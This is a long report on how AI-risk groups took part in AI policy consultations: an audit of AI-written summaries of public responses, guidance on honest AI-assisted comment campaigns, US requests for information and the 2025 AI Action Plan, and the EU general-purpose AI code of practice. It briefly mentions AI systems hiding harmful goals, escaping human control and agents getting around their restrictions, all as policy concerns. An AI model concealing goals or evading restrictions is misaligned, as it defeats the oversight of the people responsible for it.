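Each official summary was six sentences long. Mahajan used software to convert every response and every summary sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A response's coverage score was its similarity to the closest of the six sentences. Mahajan then drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. The official summaries covered the public's responses less well than the random sets did on average, scoring 9.1 percent lower for education and 8.0 percent lower for trust. Part of that gap may come from style, since people's answers probably sound more like each other than like official prose.

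Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9 percent of people on education and 15.3 percent on trust. Those figures mean less than they seem to. The audit counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average, and in any bell-shaped set of scores about 16 percent fall below that line. It is more useful to look at which people were below it. Mahajan grouped responses with similar content, and the groups fared very differently:

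| Group of responses | Topic | Number | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Rejection of AI and its implications | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
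| Workforce skills | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries mostly lost dissent. This is broadly right, but the summaries covered scepticism about AI in education almost completely, and half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation fell below the threshold for coverage. The summaries also softened nine of the 40 concepts that Mahajan matched between them and the responses, mainly concepts about urgency, opposition or risk.

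The audit doesn't show that AI caused these losses, because it had no summary written entirely by people for comparison. Any six-sentence summary would also leave out most of what 2,500 people wrote. Even so, the results should worry anyone who asks a government to halt AI development, because the summaries tended to drop that kind of demand.

The way people wrote also made some difference. The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower on a scale where the average was just over 0.5, and responses with direct, assertive language scored about 0.02 higher. Responses that were unusual for their group also scored lower. A group that wants a halt therefore has reason to say so in a full, direct sentence that answers one of the consultation's questions. These effects are small, so it isn't worth weakening the demand to make it sound more like the official text.

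It is probably more useful to check the summary afterwards. Mahajan has released an open-source tool that compares a set of responses with a summary and shows which views are missing. If a government publishes the responses, a group can run this check and send the results to officials and reporters. (Outsiders can also extract the proposals themselves, as a think tank did when it used AI to build a database of recommendations for the US AI Action Plan.)

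### Using AI honestly in a comment campaign

Every supporter should see the final text of their comment and agree to send it. Signing up for a newsletter doesn't count as agreement. The group should keep a record of what each person approved and when, and warn supporters that officials may contact them to check. Only five of the 172 people contacted in Southern California replied, and with that response rate even an honest campaign would have had trouble proving that its supporters had agreed to their comments.

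Simple identity checks are usually enough. The group can ask each supporter to confirm their email address and give a ZIP code, which helps officials see who lives in their area. Engagement specialists who spoke to Planning Magazine favored simple checks because stricter ones discourage people and create privacy risks. Before a large campaign, volunteers could phone 60 randomly chosen supporters. If they reach all 60 and all remember agreeing, the group can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of its supporters would deny having agreed.

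A model can explain the proposal, correct grammar and cut a draft to length, but every fact about the supporter has to come from the supporter. The easiest way to ensure this is to have people answer two or three questions in their own words before they use the model. Otherwise, a model asked for 1,000 distinct letters may invent 1,000 personal stories. Supporters who have nothing of their own to add should sign a joint comment. A group that has a model reword a form letter to disguise it will make the campaign look deceptive if anyone notices.

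California's new law doesn't require people to disclose that they used AI. It is still sensible to add a line such as "PauseAI organized this campaign, and I used a language model to edit my comment." Some officials may take the comment less seriously, but it would be worse for a reporter to discover the AI use later, especially if the group campaigns on the dangers of AI. In a technical brief, a person should check every citation and calculation, because the organization that signs it is responsible for any mistakes.

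Groups also need to limit how many comments they send. With a supporter's permission, an AI agent could file comments in every open proceeding that mentions AI. In California that would probably go beyond "ordinary participation by a natural person", and officials elsewhere would have good reason to ignore the comments. A safer limit is one comment per person in each proceeding that person has chosen to take part in.

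## What risk groups told the US government in requests for information, and what came of it

AI risk activists have submitted many of their ideas to the US government in response to requests for information (RFIs). Agencies have no duty to reply to the comments they receive. Researchers have since reviewed the comments on three large RFIs, which covered AI accountability in 2023, open model weights in 2024 and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025.

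### AI accountability, 2023

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, asked how audits and other checks could make AI systems more trustworthy. Catastrophic risk was in the news. Three weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published its open letter calling for a six-month pause. Before comments closed in June, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

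The roughly 1,200 individuals who submitted comments to the docket raised job loss and copyright far more often than uncontrollable systems, according to *The need for trust*, by the AI company Imbue. About two thirds described harm that AI had done to some group of people, but only 9 percent described harm to themselves. Imbue had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each comment and checked its answers against those of staff and a larger group of crowd workers.

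The commenters weren't typical Americans. About 21 percent said they were artists, compared with 1.6 percent of the US workforce. A request from the Commerce Department also probably attracts comments about income. The result is therefore poor evidence of what the public feared most, but it does suggest that few of the people who feared losing control of AI wrote to NTIA about it, even while newspapers were covering the subject.

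Three quarters of the individuals wanted AI regulation, and only 16 percent thought regulating it would be difficult. In its March 2024 report, NTIA recommended that agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems where needed, and it cited many of the comments in footnotes. NTIA could only advise, and Congress has not turned the recommendation into law.

### Open model weights, 2024

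President Biden's October 2023 executive order told NTIA to consult the public about powerful general-purpose models whose weights anyone can download. The subject matters to AI risk activists because a developer that has released a model's weights can't take them back, or stop other people from removing the model's safeguards. NTIA accepted comments from February 20 to March 27, 2024. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, counted 326 distinct ones:

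| Who commented | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Firms | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks and research groups | 25 | 8% |
| Nonprofits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Business or trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

About a third of the individual commenters were anonymous. NTIA had asked about 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and most people answered one or two. Databricks, a data and AI company that favored open models, was one of the few to answer them all.

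Most commenters supported open models, though many also mentioned risks. Aaronson contrasts this with a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23 percent supported open-sourcing powerful AI models and 47 percent opposed it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the poll, and its question mentioned biological weapons, so the exact figures may be skewed. Still, the commenters differed enough from the poll respondents to suggest that people with a professional interest in open models wrote most of the comments. A group that wanted restrictions would have had less competition there than it might have expected.

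Aaronson found that NTIA's July 2024 report gave no details of the public response. She tried for two months to interview the staff about it, but they cancelled the only discussion they had agreed to. Aaronson and Moreno used this as the American case for the "acknowledge" rating on their scale of public influence.

An agency can use comments without crediting them, however. Shortly before the deadline, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that the agency had already learned to focus on "marginal" risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models and public information already make possible. The report relied on that idea and concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should monitor the risks and be ready to act. This was roughly what most commenters wanted, whether or not they had influenced anyone. Groups that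 wanted limits on open weights got a promise of monitoring, though the administration making it had only six months left in office.

### Who answered the AI Action Plan request

On January 23, 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House science office, OSTP, took comments from February 6 to March 15. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing, posted 10,068 of them after removing duplicates and submissions that didn't respond to the request, so a campaign that sent exact copies of one letter would have added very little to the total.

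The Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, used AI to extract the recommendations and put them in a searchable database. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 submissions, or about 93 percent, came from individuals. Around 95 percent of those concerned copyright, and many were about the effects on artists. That leaves fewer than 500 individual submissions on all other subjects, including AI risk, although some of the copyright letters may have raised other worries.

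IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organizations. Other accounts say 755 organizations took part, but that figure is the total minus the 9,313 individuals, so it includes academics and others not counted as private individuals. IFP kept only the submissions it thought most likely to contain substantive policy ideas, which probably explains the difference of 34.

The organizations raised risk fairly often. IFP tagged 605 recommendations as about evidence of AI's risks, compared with 1,129 about infrastructure and 194 about export controls. A recommendation could have more than one tag. The companies building the most advanced models tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks, and think tanks concentrated on security and export controls.

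IFP considered over 90 percent of the individual submissions too short to be substantive. But when Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to discard submissions without meaningful policy input, it removed only 485 of the 10,068. The two teams evidently disagreed about whether a short letter against training AI on artists' work counts as policy input. An official using similar software would have to make the same choice, and a slightly stricter standard could exclude thousands of letters from a summary.

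### What the risk groups asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by proposing a moratorium on developing AI systems that could escape human control, including those that can improve or copy themselves. It also calls for an off-switch in all advanced AI systems and a ban on models capable of superhuman persuasion.

Jason Van Beek wrote its submission for a Republican White House. He had spent 20 years as an aide to John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader. He put the moratorium under a heading about protecting the presidency from an out-of-control AI, and proposed a council of religious leaders under the White House Faith Office to advise on AI ethics.

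Agencies might have carried out several of the institute's other requests. It asked the Labor Department to track, state by state, how AI was replacing workers. It wanted NIST to specify which security incidents companies must always report, with a 72-hour deadline for critical ones. It also proposed export controls on the most dangerous models, with no exception for open-source releases, and chips that would report their location and stop working unless someone kept renewing their license.

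In its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), ControlAI compared building artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, to building the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. It said such AI might be only two to four years away. ControlAI asked for an independent regulator, run by commissioners from both parties, that could order the shutdown of dangerous models. It also asked for a ban on superintelligence and on AI systems that improve other AI systems, and urged the president to negotiate an international agreement that included China.

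The regulator would issue three kinds of license. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2024 Commerce Department reporting proposal. Companies building an application on a licensed model would need a second. Data centers and cloud providers would need the third if they ran more than 10^17 operations per second.

That last threshold looks too low for its purpose. About 100 Nvidia H100s, a common chip in 2025, can reach it, so it would have covered many universities and ordinary companies. Even at full speed, a cluster that size would need about three years to reach the training threshold. A reviewer who did this arithmetic might have doubted the rest of the proposal too.

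The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund stayed much closer to the administration's goals. Its *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* groups the requests under nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. The fund wanted mandatory location verification for advanced chips, tougher enforcement of export controls and more intelligence on foreign AI projects. It also asked for stronger reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models, which would have restricted American companies as well as foreign ones.

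The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit that lobbied for safety legislation, called independent national security audits of advanced AI the top priority. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) lists five more requests, including faster National Science Foundation research into how AI systems reach their outputs and more field agents to enforce chip export controls. The center also wanted developers to take part in emergency planning.

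MIRI told OSTP that AI poses existential risks, but presented its recommendations as useful even to officials who disagreed. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* recommended, among other things, expanding the government's capacity to deal with AI, coordinating with China and restricting the spread of dangerous AI, while keeping the US technological lead.

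PauseAI does not appear to have publicized a submission of its own. Individuals could also submit comments, and a few wrote about AI risk. In a short letter, Davis (2025) asked the government to fund its AI Safety Institute well and to require reports on the largest training runs. Research nonprofits with similar concerns also wrote, including METR, which tests what models can do. METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) warns that AI systems may plausibly develop harmful goals and hide them. It asks for better security at AI companies and formal standards for measuring their models' capabilities.

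### Five requests traced into the plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. By then the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table compares five of the groups' requests with the plan.

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains | Result | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More research on explaining how AI works | Center for AI Policy | A research program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and NSF | Adopted | Many organizations in the IFP database |
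| Location checks on advanced chips | Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Future of Life Institute | A recommendation to explore using location features | Partly | Think tanks and members of Congress |
| Independent national security audits | Center for AI Policy | CAISI evaluations in partnership with developers | Partly | Anthropic, which wanted government testing |
| Tracking AI's effects on jobs, by state | Future of Life Institute | A Labor Department research hub, with no promise of state figures | Partly | Anthropic, which wanted better economic data |
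| A moratorium or licenses | Future of Life Institute; ControlAI | Nothing | Absent | Not among the common themes in IFP's analysis |

The research program is the closest match, but the Center for AI Policy can claim little of the credit. According to IFP, common themes among organizations included funding for research on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and defense funding to make models more reliable. The White House also had its own reason to support the research. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, explains in its recap that the plan presents it as a way to deal with unpredictable AI systems in high-stakes national security work. Risk groups and the military can both want to know why a model did something, so the government could fund the work without accepting the groups' view of extinction.

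Location checks on chips had other supporters. In May 2025, two months before the plan appeared, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require them, and TimesLIVE (2025) reported that legislators from both parties welcomed the recommendation. The plan recommended only exploring location checks, which commits the government to much less than the mandatory system the CAIS Action Fund had asked for.

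The plan also left a large gap in the controls, because a foreign company can rent advanced chips in a data center abroad without importing them. Interconnect's *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* found no restrictions on cloud services in the plan. ControlAI's license for data centers would have addressed this gap. The Commerce Department didn't take up remote access until its November 2026 rule.

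The White House's approach to audits was closer to Anthropic's request than to the Center for AI Policy's. A third-party auditor with a legal right to inspect models could report problems that a developer wanted to keep quiet, whereas CAISI works in partnership with developers and depends much more on their cooperation. Still, CAISI's new duties were a better outcome for risk groups than seemed likely in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the institute would survive. Many other organizations had also asked the government to keep or strengthen it.

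The plan also roughly matches some smaller requests. The White House wanted more monitoring of exported chips in countries where smuggling was likely, but it didn't commit to hiring the extra agents that the Center for AI Policy had asked for. It also proposed a center for sharing intelligence about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure, a weaker version of the mandatory incident reports that the Future of Life Institute had wanted. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) covers the center among the cybersecurity measures.

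The plan contradicted other requests outright. It encouraged companies to release open-weight models, while the Future of Life Institute wanted export controls on the most dangerous ones. MIRI had proposed coordinating with China, but the plan included a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

The docket offers little evidence on the dispute over whether to adapt a message to the government's priorities. The Future of Life Institute adapted its language and ControlAI mostly didn't, but both asked for prohibitions and neither got them. The CAIS Action Fund did better, but it had also asked for things the administration was more willing to do. Its less welcome proposal, to require American developers to report to the government, was also left out of the plan.

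A new regulator or a binding license would also have needed an act of Congress, and the plan set out no legislative program. The de facto licensing system that Conner described in October 2026 is closer to what ControlAI wanted than anything in the 2025 plan. But models had become much more capable by then, and there is no sign that officials took the idea from the March 2025 submissions.

Nobody can tell from the plan itself whether any of these submissions made a difference, because OSTP could reuse their text without attribution. According to Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'*, the administration had also consulted companies such as Google and OpenAI for months. A request that appears in both a risk group's submission and a company's may have reached the plan through a meeting with the company.

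### How the plan compared with the comments as a whole

Soon after the plan's release, the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, compared the plan with the comments from organizations. It found that the White House had taken up three of their common themes: AI education and job training, investment in data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and the private sector. Copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails on high-risk uses of AI were also common themes, but the plan left them out.

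On some subjects the administration went further than the comments. Only a few organizations had made "woke AI" a priority, but it became a major theme of the plan and the subject of an executive order issued the same day. The White House also told agencies to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to spend certain AI funds. That probably mattered more to risk groups, many of which were pressing for state laws, than any of the partial successes in the table.

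In May 2026 Karakanta, Christiansen, Dodds and colleagues, a team of linguists and media researchers, published a more systematic comparison, using software to identify topics in the submissions and in the plan. (Their paper is also called *Whose Voice Counts?*, but it is unrelated to Arsenault and Kreps's study of comments written with AI.) Individuals were mostly concerned about AI's impact on life, while other groups wrote more about developing the technology. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development.

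This fits the IAPP's findings, but shared topics are only a rough measure of whose requests the government granted. A company that wants fewer export controls and a nonprofit that wants more of them may use many of the same words. Some of the overlap was also inevitable, because the president had set the goal of AI dominance before anyone commented, and people who wrote about innovation and national security were responding to that goal.

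Carvão and colleagues finished their study in June 2025, too early to include the plan, but their findings help explain why risk groups had few allies among companies. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to sort the full set by outlook. Companies broadly wanted light regulation and largely did not advocate for safety, with Anthropic as the notable exception. Civil society was more open to rules that reduce risk, but that category is very broad and includes JP Morgan Chase, PepsiCo, trade associations and private individuals. Among the 45, the Center for AI Policy was the only campaign group focused on catastrophic risk.

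The copyright letters show that the number of comments on a subject had little influence on the plan. Close to 9,000 people wrote about copyright, and the plan doesn't mention it. Export controls got their own section, though only about 4 percent of the organizations' recommendations concerned them. If volunteers had spent a month collecting thousands of short letters against superintelligence, they would have had little reason to expect a better result.

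The artists may still have partly succeeded, since the plan did not mention copyright. OpenAI and Google had asked the government to support their right to train models on copyrighted material, and President Trump expressed sympathy for that position when he announced the plan, but the White House left it out of the document. Officials may have preferred to let the courts decide, since many lawsuits were under way. If the letters had any effect, they probably made officials think that endorsing the companies' position would cause too much trouble.

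### Later requests

In April 2025 the government gave the public a month to comment on its strategic plan for AI research over the next three to five years. NITRD said that officials would also consider responses to the earlier Action Plan request, so the Center for AI Policy's case for explainability research would go to the people planning research budgets without a new submission. Groups still had reason to write again, because the new request covered only the federal role in research.

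In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips companies could export to most countries. The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule. MIRI's next comment, *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), is dated one day later and supports the rule's general approach.

The comment was still partly useful because MIRI had written it to apply to export controls in general. It discussed how such controls could support a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development, and suggested changes to the limits on computing power and the definition of a controlled model. Staff working on a replacement rule could use most of this. MIRI's discussion of a pause was also relevant to a technical export proceeding, since any agreement to pause would depend on knowing where the chips are.

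The Center for AI Policy filed several narrower comments. It proposed five changes to the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and wrote to the White House budget office in support of testing AI systems that the government buys. The budget office's April 2025 instructions required agencies to test high-impact AI before using it. The Biden administration's instructions had included a similar requirement, so the center was defending an existing policy.

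When OSTP asked in September 2025 which federal rules hinder AI, the consumer group Public Citizen responded even though the question favored deregulation. The title of its *Comment on OSTP's Request for Information* (2025) puts "Hinder AI Innovation" in quotation marks. NIST's January 2026 request on the security of AI agents gave groups with technical staff a better opportunity, because NIST can use an account of how an agent got around its restrictions regardless of NIST's views on extinction risk.

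Groups with few resources can compete with companies on evidence. Tran and colleagues collected comments from 40 federal AI proceedings at ten agencies, including requests for information and proposed rules, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments and mass campaigns. Among comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. The cited research was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, so a group that relies on recent preprints won't look unusual.

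The study covers what commenters supplied and doesn't test whether officials used it. It also includes only proceedings that led to a government response, such as guidance or a report, and agencies may have been more receptive in those. Many organizations cited their own work, and a small cluster of them made over half of these self-citations. AI risk groups tend to do this too. ControlAI's submission refers readers to its own policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, and the CAIS Action Fund built its recommendations around a paper co-written by the founder of its sister organization. An official who doubts the group will doubt those sources too, so an independent study that supports the same point is worth finding.

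Tran and colleagues distinguish between issue advocates, who present evidence for one policy, and honest brokers, who set out a wider range of options. Most risk groups write as issue advocates. MIRI moved somewhat toward the honest broker role in its Action Plan response by describing its proposals as flexible options for policymakers. A group that wants a halt could go further and list what the government would need at each stage, from basic reporting to the power to stop a training run, and what evidence would justify each step. Officials who reject a halt could still use the first few items.

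## Taking part in the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

People who helped to write the GPAI Code of Practice saw three drafts and could suggest changes to each one, which no US request for information had offered. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties behind it are binding. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. (Because the Act counts cumulative training, it avoids the gap that BIS left in its reporting proposal.)

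The Act covers the extra duties in four short points, so the code had to settle most of the practical questions, such as which risks a developer must test for and whether anyone outside the company has to check the results.

### Who could join

On July 30, 2024, the Commission's AI Office opened a public consultation and a separate call for people to join the drafting. The call closed on August 25 and the consultation on September 18. A group that came back from its summer break in September could still answer the consultation but could no longer register for the drafting, and only registered participants could comment on the drafts.

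The European AI Office's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) invited anyone with relevant expertise or a relevant perspective to answer as many of its questions as they liked, in English. Comments were limited to 700 characters per box, and respondents could also upload one document. The AI Office warned that it might publish the responses but said its summary would not quote anyone directly. In its answers on copyright, COMMUNIA, a Brussels association that campaigns for the public domain, asked for safeguards for users' freedom of expression and for a small number of standard ways to opt works out of AI training. The AI Office received 427 submissions, which the chairs used to write the first draft of the code.

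*Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the European AI Office's call for participants, set stricter conditions, listed by category. Every organization had to be in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of groups that lobby EU institutions. A civil society organization also needed a physical presence in the EU, a legitimate interest in the code, and evidence that it represented people the code would affect. The AI Office advised organizations that didn't represent a wider group to work through one that did.

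Academics, other independent experts and organizations with relevant expertise didn't need a presence in the EU, but they had to prove their expertise with publications, qualifications, research projects or something similar. An American research nonprofit could therefore qualify more easily than an American campaign group. A PauseAI volunteer could apply as an individual only with evidence such as published AI research. Participants were not paid.

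Nearly 1,000 people attended the first plenary, held online on September 30. They came from developers, other companies, civil society groups and academia. The AI Office presented early results from the consultation. CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reports that developers and other participants already disagreed with each other.

The AI Office divided the work among four groups. The first covered transparency and copyright, the second how to identify and assess systemic risks, the third technical ways to reduce them, and the fourth governance inside the companies. Participants could join as many groups as they liked. Thirteen independent experts, serving as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the text. They were unpaid and could have no financial interest in the outcome.

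Yoshua Bengio chaired the third group. He had won the Turing Award and had signed both the 2023 pause letter and the statement on extinction risk. Several vice-chairs had also worked on AI safety or governance. AI risk groups could therefore expect readers who already took loss of control seriously, which may have helped them more than anything they wrote.

### Three drafts in four months

| Stage | Time for feedback | Who could comment |
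|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | July 30 to September 18, 2024 | Anyone with relevant expertise or views |
| First draft | November 14 to 28, 2024 | Registered participants and official observers |
| Second draft | December 19, 2024 to January 15, 2025 | The same |
| Third draft | March 11 to 30, 2025 | The same |
| Final code | None; published July 10, 2025 | Nobody |

The call had promised two weeks for written comments on each draft. The second and third windows were longer than that, although the second included Christmas and New Year. Participants sent 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. They could also speak at working group meetings, but the limits on speaking caused a good deal of resentment.

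In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the European AI Office's feedback form for the first draft, participants rated each numbered measure on a four-point scale from "removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could then explain the rating, suggest improvements and propose a performance indicator. Each box on transparency and copyright held 2,000 characters. The boxes on the list of systemic risks held only 500, though participants could upload a longer document at the end. Each organization could submit only one response, through a designated contact, so colleagues had to agree on a position first.

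The AI Office kept these responses confidential, so the evidence of what each group asked for comes mainly from groups that published their own comments and from leaked lobbying papers. Consumer and digital rights groups published more than most, and their objections were largely about fundamental rights. These gaps in the record make it hard to judge how much safety groups contributed.

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs said that earlier feedback had led to "substantial changes" but that they had not had time to deal with all of it. They warned that a passage might be unchanged only because they hadn't reached it yet. A group whose suggestion was missing from the second draft therefore had good reason to submit it again.

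### The list of systemic risks

The list of risks mattered because it determined what developers had to look for. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs named six:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale illegal discrimination

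They also asked participants which other risks they should add and what criteria they should use.

In the second draft, the chairs split the list of risks into two groups. Developers would have to assess the first group, the systemic risks, which still included discrimination. They would only have to consider the second, which included threats to infrastructure, public security and other fundamental rights. Civil society groups objected that this created a hierarchy of harms.

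Google and Microsoft wanted to shorten the mandatory list further. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, describes confidential papers in which both companies argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged among the optional risks. The chairs moved it to the optional list in the third draft.

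Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies coordinated and got the change they wanted. The shared wording is good evidence of coordination, though both companies could have copied a trade association's text. It is harder to show that their papers caused the change. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, the drafters explained that a model's developer can't know all the ways other companies will use it, so those companies should be responsible for applications that violate human rights. The drafters might have reached that view without lobbying. The papers are still instructive because Google and Microsoft had sent them to EU member states, whose representatives sit on the board that would assess the finished code.

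Rights groups opposed the change with legal arguments. The Center for Democracy & Technology's (CDT) *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks these models pose. CDT thought the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by counting a risk as systemic only if a model's most advanced capabilities caused it. In a letter with other groups, CDT (2025) cited a list of hazards from the engineering consortium MLCommons as proof that developers could identify such risks in practice.

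The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the working groups, called the change "UNACCEPTABLE" in its comments. It also proposed strengthening the code throughout by replacing "signatories are encouraged" with "signatories commit to". Members of the European Parliament objected too, and ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) quotes their letter accusing the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law that Parliament had agreed.

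The final code was a compromise. The mandatory list has four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights are still missing from it, but developers must also identify other risks that could be systemic, considering a broad set of factors. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that members secured important provisions on fundamental rights, while developers won important concessions.

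AI risk activists did much better than rights groups on this provision, since loss of control stayed on the mandatory list in every draft. Automated AI research lost its separate entry, but the final definition of loss of control covers models that create or improve other AI systems on their own. The narrow reading that CDT criticized favored these risks because they clearly depend on advanced capabilities. A safety group that defended the narrow list would have opposed most of the civil society organizations in the process, but if it had asked for a longer list, it might have worried that developers would spend less time on catastrophic risks. It could have avoided both problems by supporting the developers' duty to look for further risks, which would also help to catch unforeseen dangers.

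### Testing by outsiders

Independent testing was a more direct measure of how ambitious the drafters were, because the Act doesn't clearly require it. *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, The Decoder's article on the first draft, noted that the Act did not yet provide for such external audits.

Measure 17 of the first draft committed developers to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or suitable third parties. After release, they would enable further independent testing "as appropriate", which might include protecting researchers from retaliation. The chairs were unsure about the details and asked when outside testing would be counterproductive, who counted as a suitable evaluator, and how much time and access evaluators should get.

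The measure became Commitment 16 in the second draft. The third draft required developers to obtain an outside assessment before release unless they could show that the model was safe enough. The final code keeps the general requirement, with two main exceptions. Developers can skip outside evaluators if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified.

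A staff member at an AI governance nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry had resisted external evaluation, though far less than it resisted the copyright rules. The exceptions to external evaluation are broadly consistent with that pressure. But the chairs had asked about the shortage of qualified evaluators in their first draft, before most of the lobbying, so at least one exception probably reflects a practical concern they already had.

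The final text is more specific than the first draft, and easier for developers to avoid. It would still have pleased the Center for AI Policy, which had asked the US government for independent audits. Developers' search for evaluators in the EU could also create work for nonprofits such as METR, which would then learn about models they could otherwise study only from outside.

Some feedback became irrelevant because the structure of the code changed. The feedback form for the first draft had a box for performance indicators under almost every measure, and the second draft included examples of them. But in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs dropped the indicators, strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and told participants not to expect indicators in the final version. A group that had designed indicators could reuse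 its ideas only by rewriting them as measures or reporting duties.

### Whether developers had better access

From the start, the AI Office planned separate workshops where developers could discuss each round directly with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified these by saying that developers were the code's main addressees. Participants could use what they heard but not say who had said it, and the AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with everyone in the plenary.

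Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that they never received the minutes. The companies invited to the workshops reportedly included 15 from the US, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organizations had to submit questions in advance through Slido, an online tool that let participants vote for the questions they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free expression group, said that participants could react to speakers only with emojis. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council had no full list of participants, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

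Scheduling was another complaint. The third draft came nearly a month late and without warning, and participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document they wanted to discuss. Large companies could cope with this more easily than nonprofits with one or two people following the whole process.

The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's own call for participants, which reserved the workshops for developers. The Commission could have defended itself better by pointing out that the Act gives civil society only a supporting role in the drafting, and that the chairs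 could hardly write workable rules without asking the companies how they test models.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act hadn't required the AI Office to include civil society at all. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society".

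The chairs held a workshop for civil society on March 24, 2025, six days before the last deadline. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, thanked them for it in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) and praised their openness throughout. But BEUC also acknowledged that there was little room left for substantial changes, and van der Geest recalled the chairs saying much the same at the workshop, so a meeting in November would have been more useful.

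The complaints continued after the last round of comments. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the text neared completion. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also prepared a complaint about consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting, addressed to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that one of the consultants, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders told the two groups that the consultants reviewed or summarized written feedback for the chairs. If so, any bias could have affected how every participant's comments reached the chairs, but neither group showed that a summary had been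 slanted. A professor of public management the groups consulted said that business ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

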